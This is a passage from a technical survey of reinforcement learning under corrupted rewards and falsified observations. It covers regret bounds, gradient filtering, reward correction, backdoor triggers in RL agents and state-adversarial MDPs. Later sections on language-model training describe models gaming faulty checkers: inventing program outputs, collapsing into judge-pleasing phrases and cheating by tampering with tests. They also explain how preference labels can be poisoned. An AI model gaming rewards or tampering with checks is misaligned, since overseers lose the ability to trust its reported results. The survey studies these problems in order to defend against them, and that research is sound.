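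Most exploration methods are optimistic: they rate each action by its average reward plus a bonus that shrinks with the number of trials, then take the action with the highest rating. After n trials of an action in t steps, a typical bonus is √(2 ln t / n). Suppose one action always earns 1, another always earns 0.5, and an adversary reports 0 whenever the learner tries the better one. The learner returns to the better action only when that action's bonus exceeds about 0.5, which happens at most about 8 ln t times in t steps. Over a million steps, the adversary falsifies about 110 rewards, and the learner earns about 500,000 less than if it had always taken the better action.

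If at most C rewards are known to be false, the learner can add C/n to the bonus, because C false rewards between 0 and 1 shift an average of n rewards by at most C/n. The rating of the better action then never falls below 1. With C = 110, the rating of the worse action drops below 1 after about 440 trials, so the learner loses only about 220. Without the extra bonus and without an attack, this drop would take about 110 trials, so the extra bonus increases the loss even when nobody attacks.

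*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) addresses the harder case in which the learner does not know C. The adversary controls the rewards and transitions in C whole episodes, possibly all at the start. In problems with a single state, elimination is a good defence. The learner drops an action once the data rule it out, and samples uniformly from the rest. Elimination alone fails in longer episodes. If a reward comes only after 20 correct choices between two actions, uniform sampling finds it about once in a million episodes. Lykouris and colleagues therefore combine elimination with optimism, and run several learners side by side with increasing tolerance for corruption. The more tolerant learners are slower, but they correct the less tolerant ones.

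Later work reduced the regret caused by corruption. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) removed the product of C and √T from the bound, but its method is too slow for large problems. It left open whether the regret from corruption could be kept proportional to C, and Wei and colleagues showed that it can. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the MDP. It assumes a million episodes with returns between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1,000,000 guarantees nothing.

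| Method | Regret | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues, finite MDP | (1 + C)√T + C² | 111,000 | 2,001,000 |
| *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, finite MDP | √T + C² | 11,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Wei and colleagues, finite MDP | √T + C | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Wei and colleagues, linear MDP, efficient method | √((1 + C)T) | 10,050 | 31,600 |

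No method can avoid a term of order C, because an adversary can make C episodes look the same whatever the learner does, so the learner learns nothing from them. Wei and colleagues reach this limit by running learners with different guesses of C. If a learner collects clearly less reward than its guarantee allows, its guess must be too low. They also measure corruption more finely, by how far the adversary changes the Bellman operator in each episode, so a slight falsification adds only a little to C.

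These finite-MDP methods are mostly model-based. Lykouris and colleagues call their framework model-based, and Wei and colleagues build on UCBVI, which estimates the transition probabilities. For large model classes, *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) also gives a method whose corruption term matches the paper's lower bound. If C is unknown, the designer has to set a tolerance in advance, and a higher tolerance weakens the guarantee.

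The bound for linear MDPs comes closest to a model-free result. It uses LSVI-UCB, which needs no transition model but stores all past transitions. Q-learning can also explore efficiently if it adds a bonus to its Q-values. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a version, UCB-Advantage, whose regret matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors, but that guarantee assumes true rewards. Maity and Mitra's robust Q-learning tolerates false rewards, but its data must come from a simulator or a fixed behaviour policy.

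### Filtering policy gradients

A policy-gradient learner does not keep a table with a separate list of rewards for each state-action pair. Each episode yields one gradient sample, a vector with as many entries as the policy has parameters, and the learner averages these vectors. A false reward scales the whole vector. If 990 of 1,000 samples have a length of about 1 and the other ten are false, with a length of 1,000 and a shared direction, the false samples move the average by 10 in that direction.

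Trimming each gradient entry separately works poorly because it can leave an error of order σ√ε in every entry, where σ is now the spread of the true gradient samples. With d entries, the total error can reach σ√(εd), which is a thousand times σ√ε for a million parameters.

In 2021, Xuezhou Zhang and colleagues proposed filtering whole gradient samples instead. The learner finds the direction in which the samples vary most, discards those furthest out in that direction, and repeats until no direction shows more variation than true samples would. In the example, the variance along the false direction is about 10,000 rather than 1, so the ten samples stand out immediately.

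Limiting the variance of the samples that pass the filter also limits how far false samples can shift their average. If a fraction ε of these samples are false, they must lie about b/ε away from the rest to shift the average by b, which adds about ε(b/ε)² = b²/ε to the variance. If the filter allows a variance of order σ², then b is at most of order σ√ε, regardless of the number of parameters.

Like a trimmed mean, the filter can remove valid samples because they are rare. In a task where only one episode in a thousand succeeds, the successful episode produces the outlying gradient, and a strict filter would discard the only useful sample in the batch.

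### Correcting rewards with a confusion matrix

If the falsification follows known probabilities, the learner can correct it without discarding anything. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, assume that rewards take a few fixed values and that a confusion matrix gives the probability of each report for each true value. With two values, high and low, let FN be the probability that a high reward arrives as low, and FP the probability that a low reward arrives as high. The learner replaces a high report by x and a low report by y, chosen so that the average comes out right in both cases:

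- (1 − FN)x + FN·y = high
- FP·x + (1 − FP)y = low

Suppose the true values are 1 and 0, FN = 0.2 and FP = 0.1. The solution is x = 0.9/0.7 = 1.286 and y = −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. A true 1 then averages 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1, and a true 0 averages 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. With more than two reward values, the learner inverts the whole matrix.

Q-learning with these surrogate rewards converges to the true Q*. The surrogates vary more than the true rewards, so learning takes longer. Wang and colleagues' bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/(1 − FN − FP)², which is about 2 in the example. When FN + FP = 1, the reports carry no information about the true rewards, and the equations have no solution.

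With two reward values and an endless task, the agent can find the best policy without the correction. In this example, the uncorrected reports average FP + (1 − FN − FP) times the true reward, and this shift and rescaling don't change which policy is best. The correction matters when the agent can end the episode. In CartPole, a standard task, the agent earns 1 for every step that it keeps a pole upright. If 60% of these rewards arrive as −1, the average report is −0.2, and the agent does best by dropping the pole at once. The surrogates for reports of 1 and −1 are 4 and −1, which brings the average back to 1.

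Wang and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, where the best score is 200. In the noisiest setting they tabulate, deep Q-learning scored 17 when trained on the uncorrected false rewards, 186 when they were corrected with the known matrix and 189 with an estimated one. On five Atari games, correction with an estimated matrix raised PPO's score by an average of 85% at an error rate of 10% and 81% at 30%, but at 30% it lowered the score on Seaquest from 409 to 262.

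To estimate the matrix, the learner takes the most frequent report at each state–action pair as the true reward and counts how often other values appear. This requires that the true reward at each pair is fixed and is reported more often than any single false value.

A strategic adversary breaks the assumption that the error rates are the same everywhere. Suppose action A truly succeeds 60% of the time and action B 50%, the agent tries both equally often, and the adversary may falsify 10% of all rewards. If it uses the whole 10% on A's successes, A appears to succeed 40% of the time. A learner that assumes FN = FP = 0.1 corrects the two averages to 0.375 and 0.5, and still prefers B. Assuming different rates would not help, because the correction applies the same increasing linear function to both averages and so preserves their order.

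### Triggers planted during training

An adversary who controls both rewards and observations can plant a backdoor by adding a rare mark to some of the agent's observations and falsifying the rewards that follow. The agent then learns one behaviour for ordinary observations and another for marked ones. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give the practical example of an agent trained on an untrusted simulator.

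The theory of consistent falsification suggests why the agent can keep its normal return. To the agent, a marked observation is another state. If the mark appears on one step in a thousand whatever the agent does, it shifts the values of all ordinary actions by nearly the same small amount and rarely changes their order. A test without the mark would then show a normal return. Filters that check each state-action pair separately do not help, because all the rewards at the marked observations may be false even though these rewards are a tiny share of the whole run.

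### Reward channels in language-model training

AI developers fine-tune language models with policy-gradient methods. In the simplest setting, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the episode ends with one reward. Either a reward model or a checker supplies this reward. A reward model is a neural network trained on human judgements of which of two answers is better. A checker compares the final answer with a reference, runs tests on generated code, or uses another language model to judge the answer. Training with a checker is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

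An actor-critic method for a robot has to learn a value function to judge whether an action did better than expected, because the robot cannot go back to the same moment and try eight different actions. A language model can answer the same prompt many times, so group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples a group of answers and uses their mean reward in place of the learned value. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

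If one answer in a group of four is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If the checker also accepts a wrong answer, both accepted answers get an advantage of 1, so the model learns the wrong answer as strongly as the right one. If the checker accepts all four, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. Without learned values, a false reward cannot spread through the Bellman equation, but it can still affect other prompts through the network's shared parameters.

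Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to this method. The checker accepts a correct answer with probability 1 − FN and a wrong one with probability FP. Their average rewards therefore differ by

J = 1 − FN − FP,

the same number that appears in the confusion-matrix correction. Dividing by the standard deviation σ of the rewards gives an average gap in advantage of J/σ. If p is the probability of a wrong answer and η the learning rate, p changes at the rate

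−η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)².

Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers disappear, however slowly. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Rad and colleagues confirmed the change of direction at J = 0 by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs.

False acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same J. At J = 0.3, accuracy reached 14.6% with only false acceptances and 16.0% with only false rejections. The formula can explain this difference. When 85% of answers are wrong, σ is 0.44 with false acceptances and 0.21 with false rejections, so learning is about twice as fast with false rejections. Near the end of training, when almost all answers are correct, learning is faster with false acceptances.

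### How much random error is harmless?

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the rate. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, inverted the checker's verdicts at random. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced the reference answers with wrong ones. The experiments in the last two papers differ in almost every respect, though their titles seem to contradict each other.

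| Error | Model and task | Share | Score compared with clean training | Correction tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All verdicts in a group inverted at random (Plesner and colleagues) | Qwen3 8B, Python | 20% | Within 1 point | None |
| The same | Qwen3 8B, Python | 30% | About 2 points lower | None |
| Verdicts on single answers inverted at random (Plesner and colleagues) | Qwen3 8B, Python | 10% | 3.6 points lower | None |
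| Model's own mistakes as reference answers (Zhu and Kang) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 50% | 3.1 to 7.3 points lower | Five modified algorithms, no consistent gain |
| The same | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 100% | 8.5 to 10 points lower | None |
| Human mistakes in reference database queries (Zhu and Kang) | Five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters | 62% | 5.7 to 12.1 points lower | Correction for known error rates, no consistent gain |

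Inverting the rewards of a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average update still has the same direction as the clean one and 80% − 20% = 60% of its size. Inverting the rewards of single answers does more damage because it can create advantages where there should be none. If all eight answers in a group are correct, the clean advantages are zero, and they remain zero when the checker rejects all eight. If it rejects only one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 despite being correct. At a rate of 10%, single-answer inversions create false advantages in 57% of such groups.

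Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so their errors tended to average out over training, whereas a wrong reference answer stays wrong each time. Zhu and Kang's wrong answers were also ones that the model already tended to give. The model collected 149% more reward on them than on correct references, and such training strengthens its existing mistakes. Correcting for error rates failed even when the researchers supplied the true rates, because the correction assumes that errors are equally likely on every question.

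Zhu and Kang rechecked a dataset whose answers earlier researchers had treated as 100% incorrect, and found that 16.4% of them were right. The original references had listed only one of several valid answers, or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. Part of the apparent tolerance for wrong labels therefore came from labels that were actually correct.

The apparent harm from wrong labels depends on the baseline too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also used the model's most frequent mistakes as reference answers, and found that Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Those gains are relative to the model before training, whereas Zhu and Kang compare against training on clean labels. Even their model trained only on wrong labels beat the untrained model on a single attempt, by about as much as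 a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With several attempts per question, the untrained model beat the one trained on wrong labels by up to 6.1 points.

Results from one model family may not hold for another. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were inverted, although J is still 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

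Qwen2.5-Math-7B is an especially doubtful test case. Shao and colleagues found that completely random rewards raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. If so, training may bring out remembered answers whatever the rewards are. Other researchers attribute the gain to details of the training algorithm, and the cause remains unresolved.

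The prediction that noise only slows learning assumes unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the original model. El Mansouri and colleagues used such a penalty and a fixed number of training rounds, and random errors lowered their models' scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. With the penalty, Rad and colleagues' equation settles at a point that depends on J, so longer training may not close the gap.

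### Errors that the model learns to exploit

A model can learn to exploit a checker that always accepts answers with a certain feature, but it cannot learn to exploit random errors, because nothing in the answer predicts them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers and planted such features in an otherwise perfect checker. Clean training gave 86% accuracy. When the checker accepted every answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

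The difference lies in the behaviour that comes with each word. A model can write "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but with "python" it learned to write a program and invent its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the answers that contain the feature. Training collapses if the feature is common at the start and its conditional advantage is negative. If the conditional advantage is positive, accuracy levels off, because the checker soon accepts nearly everything and the advantages within each group go to zero. A rare feature with a negative conditional advantage usually disappears before it does harm.

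The initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the result. In another test the checker accepted answers close to the correct one. When Egashira and colleagues restricted this tolerance to one side of the correct answer, the checker made fewer mistakes at first but the final accuracy was lower, apparently because the model learned to err towards that side. J is no better a predictor, since it can start near 1 and fall to 0 as the model's answers change.

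False rejections do less harm to learning, even when they are extreme. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and the other wrote repetitive English that the language detector misclassified. Both went on to learn the sums.

Checkers in real use also have exploitable errors. Gupta and Joshi report that, on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. In one training run against a language-model judge that favoured certain opening phrases, 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Incomplete program tests did less harm, since they raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged,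 and the model did not learn to exploit them over 800 steps.

Statistical correction does not solve this problem. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any two-value correction of the Wang type, so researchers apply the correction after this normalization. It then mainly changes the size of the update. This can help with random errors and some formatting errors, and in one test it raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2. Gupta and Joshi found no test of the correction against an error that a model can exploit.

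Better checking helps more. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this every ten steps was enough to overcome a plateau, but preventing a collapse required doing it every two steps. In most cases the model kept producing the planted feature and learned to combine it with correct work. Li, Wu and Liu retrained a judge on the phrases that had fooled it, which prevented all eight collapses in their experiments. A new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

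### Deliberate poisoning

An adversary can deliberately create an exploitable error, and preference labels are an obvious target. A typical reward model gives each answer a score R, fitted so that answer A beats answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)). Suppose a certain phrase appears in one of the two answers in 200 out of 100,000 comparisons, and honest raters are indifferent to it. An adversary who controls half of those 200 labels can make the answer with the phrase win 150 times. The phrase then adds ln 3, about 1.1, to an answer's fitted score, although the adversary controls only 0.1% of all labels. The same number of random errors spread across the dataset would barely change the fitted scores.

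The evidence on preferences supports the same conclusion. Li, Kethireddy and Das, in a 2026 study that Gupta and Joshi cite, made the errors in preference labels depend on features of the behaviours being compared. In some settings this substantially weakened a leading method for learning from noisy preferences, and a method with no special protection often did better.

A planted bias changes the language model only if the model learns to exploit it during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues built eight biases into judges that score answers against a list of criteria. The models learned to exploit only six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and took longer when the bias had less to do with the task. An auditing program without access to the judge flagged every run in which a model had exploited a bias.

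Training data can also be corrupted before reinforcement learning starts. Khalifa and colleagues trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained solutions that cheated by tampering with the test program. Nobody had planted these solutions, but two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Selecting the examples by true reward instead of the test program's reported reward removed the effect.

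## Choosing a policy when observations may be falsified

Accurate values help an agent only if it looks them up for the right state. Even if the machine's agent has learned Q* exactly, an adversary that always shows it Cool cuts its return from 10.526 to −88. An agent that always runs slow earns 10 whatever the display shows.

An agent that looks up the wrong state in a correct table acts as if the table's values for the true state were wrong. Running fast is worth 10.526 in Cool and −1.474 in Hot, so showing Cool instead of Hot has the same effect as an error of 12 in the value of running fast in Hot. An error of 5.47 in each entry is enough to change the choice in Hot. In general, let e be the largest difference between Q*(s, a) and Q*(ŝ, a), over all actions a and all observations ŝ that the adversary can show in state s. By the earlier bound for value errors, the agent loses at most 2e/(1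 − γ). For the machine, this bound is 240, and the actual loss from Hot is 109.47.

Large action gaps protect an agent against false rewards but make false observations more harmful. In Hot, where the gap is 10.95, the agent loses that amount each time the adversary deceives it.

### The state-adversarial MDP

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard model of this problem, the state-adversarial MDP. It is an ordinary MDP with a set B(s) of permitted observations for each state s. When the true state is s, the adversary picks an observation ν(s) from B(s), and the agent draws its action from π(· | ν(s)). The reward and the next state still depend on the true state and the action. B(s) usually contains the states within some radius of s, such as all positions within the error of a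 GPS receiver.

For a fixed policy π, the worst adversary solves an MDP of its own, as in the more general construction of McMahan and colleagues. That MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so the adversary gains nothing by randomising. Let Ṽ(s) be the agent's value under the worst adversary. In each state, this adversary minimises the agent's expected reward plus the discounted worst-case value of the next state:

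Ṽ(s) = min_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σ_a π(a | ŝ) [r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Ṽ(s′)].

The right-hand side is a contraction for the same reason that the Bellman operator T is, so the values converge to Ṽ when it is applied repeatedly, whatever the starting values.

If the adversary can show either state at any time and the agent follows the machine's optimal policy, the equations are

- Ṽ(Cool) = min{2 + 0.9 Ṽ(Hot), 1 + 0.9 Ṽ(Cool)}
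- Ṽ(Hot) = min{−10 + 0.9 Ṽ(Hot), 0.9 Ṽ(Cool)}

where the first term in each pair is the result of showing Cool and the second is the result of showing Hot. The first sweep from zeros gives the short-sighted attack described earlier, which shows Hot when the machine is Cool. In the second sweep, showing Cool there gives −7 and showing Hot gives 1.9, so the adversary switches to the truth, and the values converge to −88 and −100.

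Zhang and colleagues also bound the loss in terms of how strongly the policy reacts to a change in the observation. They measure this reaction by the total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), which is half the sum of the absolute differences in the action probabilities. The loss is at most the largest such distance multiplied by

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] max |r|.

A policy that ignores its observations has a distance of zero and loses nothing when they are falsified. The machine's optimal policy has a distance of 1, and the bound is 1,820, far above the actual loss of 109.47. The bound is too loose to certify a controller, but it suggests penalising this distance during training.

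### Randomised policies and conflicts between states

Unlike an ordinary finite MDP, a state-adversarial MDP may have no policy that is best from every state, and a randomised policy can do better than every deterministic one.

The machine shows both effects. Let the agent ignore the display and run fast with probability x at every step. Its values are

V(Cool) = 10 + x − 99x² and V(Hot) = 9 − 10x − 99x².

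With x = 0.005, the randomised policy is worth 10.0025 from Cool and 8.95 from Hot, compared with 10 and 9 for always running slow. Under the worst adversary, the other three deterministic policies are worth −88 from Cool, because the adversary can make the agent run fast in Hot every time. The randomised policy is therefore better from Cool than any deterministic policy.

The gain comes from isolated fast steps. Running fast once in Cool and slow from then on gives a return of 2 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.1, which is 0.1 more than never running fast. Two fast steps in a row greatly reduce the return, but they occur with probability only of order x².

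No policy that uses only the current observation is best from both states. The adversary can keep the display fixed on either Cool or Hot. The agent then runs fast with the same probability at every step, so the two formulas apply. A policy that guarantees the maximum of 9 from Hot must therefore never run fast, whatever the display shows, and such a policy has a value of only 10 from Cool.

The conflict is much larger in an example by Zhang and colleagues, with three states in a ring and γ = 0.99. In each state the agent can stay or move on. Moving earns 1 in state 1, staying earns 1 in states 2 and 3, and every other choice earns 0. The adversary can show the agent any state.

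| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without an adversary, the first policy earns 100 from every state. Under attack, only a policy that always stays can earn 100 from states 2 and 3. That policy earns nothing from state 1, where tossing a coin earns 50.

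The designer can resolve the conflict by specifying how likely the system is to start in each state. In *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, Han, Su and colleagues (2022) prove that if there are finitely many states and actions, some policy maximises the worst-case value averaged over the starting states. Their result also covers several cooperating agents, each with its own adversary. On the machine, occasionally running fast improves this average only if the probability of starting in Cool exceeds 10/11. Otherwise, the best policy without memory is to always run slow.

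### When the ordinary optimal policy is already robust

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that such conflicts are rare in practice. They assume that every observation in B(s) has the same best actions under Q* as the true state s. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead define the adversary so that it can show only observations that meet this condition.

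Under either version, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy against the adversary. The agent's action is optimal in the true state whatever it observes, so the policy's value stays at V*(s). No other policy can do better under attack, because a policy combined with an adversary is one way of acting in the original MDP, and no way of acting there has a value above V*(s).

The formal proof uses an operator that replaces Q(s, a) by

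r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) min_{ŝ ∈ B(s′)} Q(s′, the best action at ŝ under Q).

The operator adds the reward to the discounted value of the action that the adversary can induce at the next state. Under the assumption, Q* is a fixed point of the operator. But the operator is not a contraction, so applying it repeatedly may not converge to Q*.

The assumption fails for the machine because the best action is fast in Cool and slow in Hot. If the adversary may show only observations with the same best action as the true state, it must always show the true state, so the theorem holds only because its assumption rules out the attack.

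The 2024 assumption is very restrictive when states are continuous. Suppose the states form a connected region and the adversary can show the agent any state within an observation radius ρ of the true one. A chain of steps, each shorter than ρ, then links any two states, and under the assumption the best actions stay the same at each step. The same actions are therefore best in every state, so the agent doesn't need to observe anything.

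Li and colleagues prove that exceptions to their assumption lie close to states where two actions tie or where Q* jumps. They estimate the volume of these exceptions at about ρ^n in n dimensions, which is right if the ties are isolated points. However, the border between regions with different best actions is usually a surface, and the states within ρ of a surface have a volume of order ρ. An agent may also spend much of its time near such a border, as a thermostat does near its switching temperature.

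The harm near a border, where the best action changes, depends on how smoothly Q* varies. If it varies smoothly, the two actions are almost equally good, and the loss is small for a small ρ by the bound 2e/(1 − γ). If it changes abruptly, as beside a cliff, a small shift in position can turn a safe step into a fall, and the loss can be large even if such places are rare.

The assumption is most plausible for camera images, since slight pixel changes rarely make one situation look like another that requires a different action. On four Atari games, agents that Li and colleagues trained for robustness scored about the same with and without an attack that searched for harmful pixel changes in ten gradient steps. But a fragile agent can also keep its score if the attack is weak. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng,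 2026) reports that an ordinary deep Q-learning agent on a small continuous grid scored 4.08 without an adversary and 4.06 under a ten-step gradient attack. Adversaries trained against the agent reduced its score to −18.12.

Even if the optimal policy were robust, ordinary training could produce a fragile one. Deep Q-learning reduces the average error in its value estimates, which can be tiny even if the estimates are badly wrong at many small, scattered spots. If these spots are less than ρ apart, the adversary can always reach one. Li and colleagues construct an example in which the learned policy is nearly optimal without an adversary, but almost every state has a harmful observation nearby. In that example, if the largest error is small, and not just the average, only states near a border between actions are vulnerable.

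In a later paper from the same group, *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) found a conflict in practice. They compared standard policy-gradient training with training against the strongest adversary on four simulated robots. Adversarial training reduced the return without an attack by 32% to 72%. For the four-legged Ant, this return fell from 5,381 to 1,709, while the return under the worst attack rose from −3,107 to 1,648. Li and colleagues still hold that both kinds of training have the same best policy, and argue that the strongest adversaries create poor local optima where gradient methods get stuck. They support this with a two-state example in which their assumption holds and adversarial training can still get stuck. The robot results alone do little to distinguish this explanation from a real conflict between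 robustness and return without an attack.

### Memory and beliefs

The policies considered so far use only the current observation, but an agent with memory can often work out the true state from its own actions. On the machine, a slow step always leads to Cool and a fast step always leads to Hot, so an agent that remembers its last action does not need the display. If it doesn't know the starting state, it can run slow once and then alternate between fast and slow.

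| Policy on the machine | Worst case from Cool | Worst case from Hot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimal policy | −88 | −100 |
| Always slow | 10 | 9 |
| Fast with probability 0.005 | 10.0025 | 8.95 |
| Slow once, then alternate from memory | 10.474 | 9.474 |

Of the policies in the table, the one with memory has the best guarantee from both states. The conflict between states now affects only the first step. If the adversary hides the starting state, an agent that starts by running fast gains 0.053 if the machine is Cool and loses 10.95 if it is Hot, so it should start this way only if the odds of Cool are better than 208 to 1.

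In less predictable systems, the agent can keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible true state. If the adversary follows a fixed rule, the agent's problem becomes a partially observable MDP, as Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) explain in *Probabilistic Perspectives on Error Minimization in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. After taking action a and observing ŝ′, the agent updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

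b′(s′) ∝ P(ŝ′ | s′) Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

Suppose the display shows Cool 20% of the time when the machine is Hot, and always shows Cool when the machine is Cool. If the agent considers both states equally likely and then sees Cool, the probability of Hot is 0.1/0.6, or one in six. The agent should still run slow, because even at that probability, the possible loss from running fast when the machine is Hot far outweighs the possible gain.

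This update requires the transition probabilities and the adversary's rule, so it isn't model-free. A policy can instead take the whole history as input, but Belaire and colleagues think this takes too much computation and base their policies on only the current observation.

If the adversary can respond to the agent's policy, its falsifications have no fixed probabilities, and the problem becomes a game in which only the adversary sees the true state. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) defines the value of a policy in such a game as its worst-case expected return from a given starting distribution. Algorithms for these games, such as those in *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019), compute upper and lower bounds on the best value for each belief. These algorithms need a model of the system, and the NP-hardness result of McMahan and colleagues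 still applies.

A simpler method, from Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tracks which states are possible without assigning probabilities to them. In small finite problems, it works as follows:

1. Start with the set M of all states.
2. After each observation, remove from M every state in which the adversary could not have shown that observation.
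3. Take the action whose lowest Q-value over the states in M is highest.
4. Replace M by the set of all states that this action could lead to, and return to step 2.

In the machine example, M starts as {Cool, Hot}. When the agent uses Q* as its table, the lowest value across these states is 9.474 for slow and −1.474 for fast, so it runs slow. M then shrinks to {Cool}, and the agent alternates between fast and slow from then on.

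The method ignores how likely each state is. Suppose running slow in Hot cools the machine only 99% of the time and the adversary can show either state. The agent can then never rule out Hot, so it runs slow forever and earns 10 from Cool. But after two slow steps, the probability of Hot is at most 0.0001. An agent that runs slow twice and then repeats the sequence fast, slow, slow earns about 10.27 from Cool, whatever the display shows.

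Venkatesh and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses by being this cautious. Their first test was a 5 × 5 grid where each step gives a reward of −1, one cell gives 10 and another gives −10, and the adversary can report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. The second was the continuous grid mentioned earlier. The table gives each agent's average score against adversaries trained against it.

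| Agent | 5 × 5 grid, no adversary | 5 × 5 grid, adversary | Continuous grid, no adversary | Continuous grid, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 7.35 | −612 | 4.08 | −18.12 |
| Worst-case choice over tracked states | −687 | −435 | 3.67 | 1.34 |
| Worst-case choice without memory | – | – | −0.55 | −28.22 |

On the continuous grid, the method removed most of the damage with little downside when the agent had memory, but without memory the agent did worse than ordinary Q-learning. On the 5 × 5 grid, the defended agent scored lower without an adversary than the ordinary agent did with one, so the defence did more harm than the attack. At each step, an average of 3.64 cells remained possible as the agent's true position, often including one next to the penalty cell, and about 70% of episodes ran to the limit of 1,000 steps.

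The defended agent's performance also depends on what the adversary knows. On the 5 × 5 grid, the agent scored −159 against adversaries that could not see its set of possible states and −435 against those that could. Testing such an agent only against the first kind would overestimate its robustness.

Sun and Zheng also use the worst case over possible states in the learning target, but their operator is not always a contraction and may have no fixed point. Venkatesh and colleagues found that most of the protection comes from how the agent chooses actions during deployment. The agent must therefore search its set of possible states at every decision, and it must know which transitions are possible.

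### Uncertain dynamics

A robust MDP models a different uncertainty. The agent sees the true state, but the transition probabilities can be anything within a known set. If an adversary chooses them separately for each state–action pair, the optimal robust values satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min_p Σ_s′ p(s′) max_a′ Q(s′, a′),

where p ranges over the permitted probabilities for that pair. This operator is a contraction, so the equation has exactly one solution, and the greedy policy for it is best from every state. The conflict in state-adversarial MDPs does not arise, because the agent can choose its action separately in each true state. In the state-adversarial case, it must act the same way in all states that look alike.

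Memory can still matter in some robust models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes one in which the best action depends on both the state and how many times the transition probabilities have deviated.

Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, give a model-free method for one type of uncertainty. They assume that the system follows the training dynamics with probability 1 − R, and with probability R moves to a state of the adversary's choice. They write their update for costs. For rewards, it becomes

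Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ(1 − R) max_a′ Q(s′, a′) + γR min_u max_a′ Q(u, a′)],

where u ranges over all states. The update mixes the value of the observed next state with the value of the worst state in the table. With R = 0, it is ordinary Q-learning.

The target depends on the unknown transition probabilities only through an average over next states, so one observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of it and the learner doesn't need a model. The method converges with probability 1 under the usual conditions on visits and step sizes. It stores the same table as ordinary Q-learning and needs the same number of samples up to a constant factor. The designer must choose R in advance.

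Wang and Zou's learner trains on true transitions and prepares for them to differ when its policy is used. In Maity and Mitra's setting, the real dynamics stay the same, but an adversary falsifies next states in the training data.

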